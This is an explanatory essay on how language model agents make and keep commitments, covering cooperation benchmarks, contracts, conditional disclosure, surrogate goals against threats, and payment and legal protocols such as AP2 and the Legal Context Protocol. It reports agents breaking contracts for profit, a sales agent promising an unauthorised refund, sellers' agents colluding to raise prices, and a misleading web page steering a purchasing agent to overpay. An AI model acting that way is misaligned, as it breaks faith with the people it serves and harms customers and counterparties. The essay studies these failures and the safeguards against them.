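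If agents can write a wide enough range of contracts and everyone sees everything, selfish play provably leads to the highest possible total reward. This holds for every equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. But the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the other player gets 1 without a contract, so the proposer can charge a signing fee of 1 and end up with 3 while the other still gets 1. If several agents can propose contracts, the guarantee fails, because an agent can use one contract to strengthen its position in bargaining over the next.

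Yan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave commitment devices to language model agents. The agents reached the best joint outcome in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They benefited less from the devices in Harvest, a longer game in which players can exhaust a shared supply of apples.

### Four mechanisms compared

CoopEval, the benchmark that supplied the trust game, compares contracts and mediators with two older ways of sustaining cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. Every model played every other in four games:

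- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- the trust game;
- a public goods game, in which three players can each contribute to a pool that grows by half and pays out equally;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2.

The mechanisms worked as follows:

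- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, each player proposed a mediator, the players voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
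- Under contract, each player proposed a payment for each action and the players voted. The winning contract took effect only if all of them signed.

The table gives average payoffs. The last two columns show results averaged over the games, on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 100 (universal cooperation). The first of these columns shows the results with equal numbers of each model, and the second shows the results after simulated evolution.

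| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Score | After evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | |
| No mechanism | 1.10 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 1.02 | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 1.36 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 1.05 | 23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 1.09 | 32 | – |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 1.17 | 59 | 99 |
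| Mediation | 1.83 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 1.24 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 1.84 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 1.44 | 80 | 100 |
| Everyone cooperates | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 100 | |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

In theory, repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation, but their results differed widely in practice. Repetition did best in the trust game, so it could help a buyer with a regular supplier, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and they defected against recent defectors 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They did worse when they saw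 more of the past. The models were therefore poor at treating a partner's good record with others as a reason to cooperate.

Contracts beat mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when the winning mediator was sound. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The models were fairly good at designing contracts. Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the other player did, under 81 per cent of their proposals in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94 per cent in public goods. The trust game was harder, and Claude's contracts succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

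A contract can also leave a player worse off than no contract. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B earned 1.78 on average under contracts, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation, while Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Claude's result varied greatly between runs, and there were only three runs of each pairing. Still, a principal whose agent signs contracts has reason to worry that the agent will accept terms too generous to the other side, as well as that the terms will be broken.

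Tewolde and colleagues also simulated evolution in a population where models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out and payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became almost complete, because the occasional defectors earned less and disappeared. The simulation only changed the mix of six fixed models, all released in 2025 or earlier, so it did not test new agents designed to exploit the mechanisms.

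### Contracts in code and in words

The contracts in that benchmark are short lists of payments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) lets agents negotiate richer terms. Two copies of a model cross a small board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so each often needs the other's chips. They can promise to use their chips for each other's moves, but nothing enforces these promises. Across six models, agents failed to keep 32 per cent of them, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

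In the coded version of the contract, a judge model turned the negotiated terms into a list of squares and who would pay for each, both players approved the list, and software made the payments. In the ordinary-language version, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with the coded contract and 46 per cent with the ordinary-language one.

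The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. Agents with a contract written in code then arranged the missing payments, while agents with one in natural language more often assumed the contract was enough. The judge was highly accurate, so the problem was mostly that the agents misunderstood their own agreement. Most models played each board only once.

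### What enforcement requires

In CoopEval, software monitors every action and makes every payment, but a real contract needs somebody to do both. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without enforcement. In its simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Language model agents broke the contract for extra profit in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, even against partners who kept to it. Making the contract easier to fulfil did not stop them. Instructions not to defect, or incentives from an institution, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, though the agents earned considerably less.

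The simulation also shows why a missed delivery is poor proof of a breach, since an honest supplier's food can spoil. Suppose whoever enforces the contract charges a defector with probability *q* and wrongly charges a cooperator with probability *f*. Defecting raises a player's expected payment by (*q* − *f*)*t*. It gains 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, so the contract works only if

(*q* − *f*)*t* > 1.

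With perfect records, any *t* above 1 is enough. If the enforcer catches half of all defectors but also charges 30 per cent of cooperators, *t* must exceed 5. If it cannot tell defectors from cooperators, no payment is large enough. For example, no payment can enforce a promise to "take care" with the parts if nobody can observe the care.

A contract can sometimes depend on the outcome instead of the players' actions. Christoffersen and colleagues showed that this works if each player's deviation leads to a different, recognisable outcome. By contrast, if parts go missing from a warehouse that two firms share, nobody can tell from the loss alone which firm to charge.

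The payment also cannot exceed what the agent has to lose. An agent may own nothing, and Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and end agents at will, so it may have no lasting reputation either. In their game, a player who cannot supply a promised chip scores 0. That penalty can't deter a player who no longer expects to reach the goal and would score 0 anyway.

The usual remedy is for the principal to leave a deposit with a third party. In the trust game, a deposit of 12 is more than the 10 the supplier would gain by breaking its promise. If a rival's offer raises that gain to 15, the supplier will break the promise and forfeit the deposit. The ordinary buyer still comes out ahead, because it receives 12 instead of the 10 it would have earned from the delivery. The buyer whose production line would stop needs 36 to be as well off as if it had not relied on the promise. For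 losses that large, the parties may need a court that can reach the principal's other assets.

### When the parties don't know what to agree

Enforcement does not help if the two sides cannot find terms both will accept. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory.

The territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 is strong with probability 0.2. It would win a war 80 per cent of the time if strong and 40 per cent of the time if weak. Only Country 2 knows which it is. A strong Country 2 will therefore accept no less than 0.7 of the territory (0.8 − 0.1), and a weak one no less than 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1).

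Country 1 does best by offering 0.3. It then keeps 0.7 if Country 2 is weak, and fights if Country 2 is strong. The war wastes 0.2, although both sides would have preferred a settlement that gave a strong Country 2 a share of 0.8.

Binding promises alone cannot prevent this. A treaty that gave 0.8 to a strong Country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one would fail, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong. A treaty with the same split in both cases would also fail, because a strong Country 2 needs 0.7 and Country 1, which expects 0.42 from war, won't give up more than 0.58.

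Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess which of two locations to attack, and the losses from a wrong guess are too large to justify the risk. If Country 2 would lose more from a successful attack than it could gain from the better deal, it will refuse the inspection and fight.

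DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure itself conditional. Country 2 commits to admit the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to the treaty and to leaving the weak point alone. Country 1 commits to both on condition that Country 2 admits the inspectors. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and a weak one still gets 0.3. Country 1 averages 0.60 instead of 0.58. If either side submits a different commitment, the other reveals nothing and punishes that side.

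They proved a folk theorem like the one for programs. With conditional disclosure, an equilibrium can reach any achievable outcome as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their own information. The information must be verifiable, meaning that a player can withhold it but not fake it.

They also extended Oesterheld's simulating program to this setting, keeping its small probability *e* of cooperating without checking. A player who submits something else can gain at most (1 − *e*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. This limit is about 11 per cent of that payoff when *e* is 0.05 and 2 per cent when *e* is 0.01.

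A supplier faces a similar problem if proving its costs would also expose its other customers' orders. Showing its agent's code could reveal the same secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the strategy from the private data, or placing copies of both agents in a sealed environment that deletes everything if a copy tries to share information without permission. They acknowledge that no AI system or human institution today has the transparency and commitment their model assumes.

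### Threats

The same abilities make threats more credible. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe an example in which Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob loses the market if the agent gives in, but if it refuses and Alice is committed, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

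Bob could commit his agent never to give in. This protects him only if Alice learns of it before she commits herself, and it leaves her worse off, so she has a reason to resist it. The researchers propose a "surrogate goal", in which Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

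The study tested four ways of giving a language model such a goal, using 101 scenarios. A plain instruction worked much less well than fine-tuning or a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the first prompt is used to detect a threat to burn money, the second to rewrite it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and the third to get the model's response to the rewritten version. The third prompt never mentions burning money, because doing so could reveal that the threat is harmless and make the model refuse too readily. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, a much older model.

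The remedy limits the damage when a threat fails, but it does not stop Alice from coercing Bob. It also works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares equally about both outcomes, so Bob must first solve the problem of credible commitment. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent gives in to it slightly more often.

### Races to commit first

A player can also gain by committing to a demand before the other side does. Suppose two firms are dividing 10 units and would normally take 5 each. Each can instead commit in advance to accept only a deal that gives it at least 8. If only one commits, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both commit, the deal fails and both get nothing.

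If neither firm can see whether the other has committed, there is an equilibrium in which each commits 60 per cent of the time. Committing yields 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 on average, and waiting yields 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.2, so neither firm has a reason to change. The deal fails 36 per cent of the time, and both firms are worse off than if neither had been able to commit. If commitments are visible, each firm wants to be first, which pushes both to commit before they know much about each other or the deal. Fast software agents could make this race very short.

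Conditional commitments reduce the danger, because a firm can promise to take 5 if the other does the same. But the firms' conditions must be compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that developers who don't coordinate may build devices that cannot verify each other, and that parties may still disagree about which of several efficient outcomes is fair.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off than under their original instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the other side can verify afterwards. Such verification is easier to arrange than reading an agent's code in advance, but it deters an agent from breaking a commitment only if the agent would end up worse off for doing so.

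### Agreements against outsiders

Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm people outside the agreement, as it does when firms collude. In their traveller's dilemma game, for example, the players are sellers, and "full cooperation" means that both charge the highest price. Contracts raised the sellers' average payoff from 2.19 to 4.13, a gain that customers would pay for in a real market.

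A platform that enforces contracts could refuse terms that fix prices, and a regulator could read a mediator's published plan. Both remedies work only if the agents need the platform or the mediator, and programs that read each other's code need neither. Repetition alone raised the sellers' payoff to 3.08, and to the maximum of 5 after simulated evolution, with no contract for a regulator to inspect.

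## Signed mandates and legal liability

The contracts in those experiments work because software monitors every move and collects every payment. Firms that trade with agents in 2026 have weaker protection. They can check a signed payment authorisation, keep a record of the terms and, if the agent breaks a promise, make a claim against whoever is responsible for it.

### A purchase under a signed mandate

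A mandate is a digitally signed document that authorises an agent to buy something within stated limits. Google announced a standard for such documents, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase in which a user lets an agent buy one pair of gold sneakers from one named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour. The user then leaves, and the purchase goes as follows:

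1. Before the user leaves, a screen that involves no language model shows them the limits, and they approve them, for example with a fingerprint. This produces two signed "open" mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key can't use them.
2. The agent fills a basket. The shop returns a signed checkout with the item, the price of $199 and a 30-day return policy.
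3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates that contain the hash of this checkout and are tied to the open ones.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the amount, the payee and any other payment limits, then releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the order respects the user's limits on shops and items. Its payment processor checks the token.
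6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code for all these checks, even when a language model handles the rest of the shop's communication. If a dispute follows, the parties can put together this record:

| Document | Signed by | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user, or the agent's provider | The limits |
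| Checkout | The shop | The item, price and terms on offer |
| Closed mandates | The agent | That the agent accepted this checkout |
| Receipts | The shop and the processor | Whether the order and the payment went through |

In the first row, the user can sign with their own key, but AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign for them, as in the sample purchase. This is a weakness because the shop must then rely on the provider's claim that the user agreed.

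Version 0.2 of the protocol added support for purchases made in the user's absence. Google released it in April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's group now working on payments.

Agents shop for real customers, but it is unclear how many of their purchases use AP2. Meta reported that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*), but these figures don't show which protocol handled the purchases. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make the competing protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

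### Authorised does not mean well chosen

A valid mandate shows that somebody authorised a purchase within certain limits, but not that the agent will act well within them. If one approved shop sells a pair of sneakers for $140 and a misleading web page leads the agent to pay $199 at another, every check still succeeds and the user overpays by $59.

AP2's designers expected this. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and use the mandate's limits to cap the damage. A more specific mandate sets a tighter cap. A user who names one product at one shop risks little, while a user who asks for "something nice for under $1,000" gives the agent much more room for error. A shop that is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to confirm first.

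Limits on repeated purchases are harder to enforce because somebody has to keep a running total. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a mandate while an earlier attempt is still open, but enforcing this rule depends partly on the agent's own software. Payment companies may reject overlapping attempts but don't have to.

The mandate mainly reassures the seller that the buyer approved the payment. The purchasing agent waiting for its truck worries instead that the supplier won't deliver. The signed checkout matters more to this buyer because it records what the supplier offered. But the protocol ends with the receipts and doesn't make the supplier send the truck.

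### Finding the principal behind an agent

An identity credential is a signed statement about an agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes credentials that identify the trained model, the agent's configuration or the running process from those that show who gave the agent its authority. The first three kinds help a counterparty recognise the agent, but they don't show what it will do, and neither does a proof of its weights. A credential for delegated authority lets the counterparty trace the agent to a person or firm it can hold responsible.

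Many organisations don't yet give each agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9 per cent treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, a signature made with it can't show which of them signed. Actions are also hard to trace when one agent hires another, which hires a third. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such chains, and AP2 defers this verification to later work.

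### Whose promise it is

An agent is not a legal person. It can't own money or appear in court as a party, so a promise it makes can bind only its principal. Rules for contracts made by electronic agents are older than language models. Ohio's law on electronic transactions, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did, and that an electronic agent can form one with a person. Other law determines the contract's terms.

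The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a more detailed text in 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. It covers systems that don't always respond in the same way, and so fits language model agents. In the text that UNCITRAL (2025) published, four rules matter most here:

- A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it (article 5).
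- An act by the system counts as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. It still counts if the result was unexpected (article 7).
- The other side may not rely on an act if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the principal didn't expect it (article 8).
- Using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law, unless another law provides otherwise (article 10).

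The parties can agree to change some of these rules to make promises firmer. A supplier could agree that every message signed with a certain key counts as its own, and give up the defence in article 8. It would then have no excuse if its agent made a foolish promise. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated contracts between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not adopted their May draft.

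Lawyers disagree about how much remains to be settled. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, and law professor David Hoffman argue in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that the legal system is not ready for contracts between agents. Yet the association points out that contract law has long accepted automated contracts. Both claims can be true, because a court may accept that agents can form contracts and still struggle to determine what a particular agent agreed to and whether it had the authority. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* notes that no binding precedent settles whether an agent accepts the seller's posted terms for its principal simply by going ahead with a purchase.

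### A record of the terms

The Legal Context Protocol is meant to solve the problem of proof. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that resolves disputes outside the courts, launched it in June 2026 with the blockchain company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors.

The seller puts a small file at a standard address on its website, containing a link to its terms and a hash of them. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, hashes them and compares the result with the published hash. If the hashes match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, the hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can hash its copy and show that it is the version that applied. A seller therefore can't quietly replace a 30-day return policy with a 14-day one after the sale.

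Under the draft published before the launch, the parties can also have the buyer sign to accept the terms, and can name the law and forum for disputes. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* recommends that a human review any commitment above a value the buyer has chosen.

The Legal Context Protocol doesn't check whether the terms are fair or whether anybody keeps them. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only makes it provable. The protocol also doesn't solve the problems of model mistakes and missing authority, as McCormack's podcast for the association, *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, explains. A signature shows that somebody used a certain key, but not that the principal had authorized the agent to sign.

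### A refund nobody authorised

Suppose the manufacturer wants $900 worth of brackets but isn't sure they will fit. Its purchasing agent asks about returns, and the supplier's sales agent replies that the manufacturer can have a full refund within 60 days. The supplier never authorised this, and its published terms allow 30 days. The manufacturer orders the brackets, finds that they don't fit and sends them back on day 45. The supplier refuses to refund the money.

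The manufacturer can easily prove the order, the price and the payment. It can also prove which terms the supplier had published, but those terms favour the supplier. The promise of 60 days exists only in the conversation, which neither protocol records by default. The manufacturer needs its own copy of the message and evidence that it came from the supplier, such as a digital signature. Before paying, its agent could have avoided the problem by insisting on a terms document that included the 60 days.

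If a court accepts the message and the country has enacted the Model Law, the promise counts as the supplier's, because the supplier used the agent to deal with customers. To avoid the promise under article 8, the supplier must meet both parts of the test. It could argue that the manufacturer should have noticed the conflict with the published terms. But a firm that lets a language model answer customers' questions can hardly claim that it could not have expected a wrong answer about returns. The supplier would have a much better case if the agent had promised to refund ten times the price.

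A US court would probably ask whether the agent had authority to offer 60 days. The supplier never gave it actual authority to do so. The manufacturer could still win by showing apparent authority, meaning that the supplier's own conduct gave the manufacturer good reason to think the agent could make such an offer. It could also win if the supplier approved the promise afterwards. If the buyer were a consumer, consumer protection law might allow a refund whatever the terms were.

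Pursuing a strong claim may still lose money. If the manufacturer has a 70 per cent chance of winning $900 and will spend $400 that it can't get back, the claim is worth $230 on average. If the supplier is nearly bankrupt and could pay only half, the manufacturer would lose $85 on average. A supplier that knows this has little reason to worry about being sued when its agent breaks a promise on a small order.

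### The same refund with a deposit

Now suppose a third party holds $900 of the supplier's money until the return period ends. The manufacturer doesn't have to sue, and the supplier can't spend the money first. But the holder follows the terms of the deposit. If they allow refunds for only 30 days, the holder gives the money back to the supplier on day 31, and the sales agent's promise of 60 days is as hard to enforce as before. The same is true if software holds the money and releases it on proof, because the proof has to match conditions that the parties wrote in advance.

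A deposit can cover promises that nobody foresaw if its terms are general enough to include them. For example, the supplier could agree that the deposit's holder will pay any refund, up to $900, that the supplier's agent promises in a signed message. The supplier would then lose money on the agent's mistakes even if nobody sued, so it would have a strong reason to control what the agent can sign.

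Deposits are expensive for a firm with many customers. A thousand open orders of this size would tie up $900,000, which costs about $11,800 over 60 days at 8 per cent annual interest. Liability ties up no money until something goes wrong. The Legal Context Protocol draft leaves the choice to the parties, because the choice depends on the deal's value, how far they trust each other and what it costs to pursue a claim.

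### When liability makes a promise credible

Liability gives a counterparty good reason to rely on an agent only if three things are true of its principal.

Before relying on an agent's promise, a buyer needs the principal's verified name and a country whose courts or arbitrators can reach the principal. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), written by the head of the FIDO Alliance, treats who is behind an agent's transaction as an unresolved question.

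**It can pay.** A principal can't lose more than it has. If it owes damages *D*, owns assets *W* and has a chance *q* of having to pay, it expects to lose

*q* × min(*D*, *W*).

In the version of the trust game where a failed delivery stops the production line, full compensation is 36, and the supplier gains 10 by breaking its promise. If *q* is 0.7, a rich supplier expects to lose 25.2 and keeps the promise. A supplier with assets of 12 expects to lose only 8.4, so it breaks the promise, even though the law and the damages owed are the same. A buyer dealing with such a supplier should ask for a deposit, insurance or a guarantee from a richer parent company.

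Liability can influence the agent only through what the principal does, because the model itself pays nothing. Suppose the sales agent makes an unauthorised refund promise in one conversation out of 200, and each promise costs the supplier $900. That averages $4.50 per conversation, so any check that prevents these promises for less is worth buying. Even a supplier that rents a closed model can compare each offer with its refund rules before the message goes out. If no affordable check works, liability still compensates the buyer, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to do what it said.

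Liability is therefore most useful when the principal is tempted to break a commitment. If a rival offers more for the truck on Wednesday night, the supplier decides whether to send it elsewhere, and the prospect of paying damages directly affects that decision. Liability does much less to prevent an agent from forgetting the delivery.
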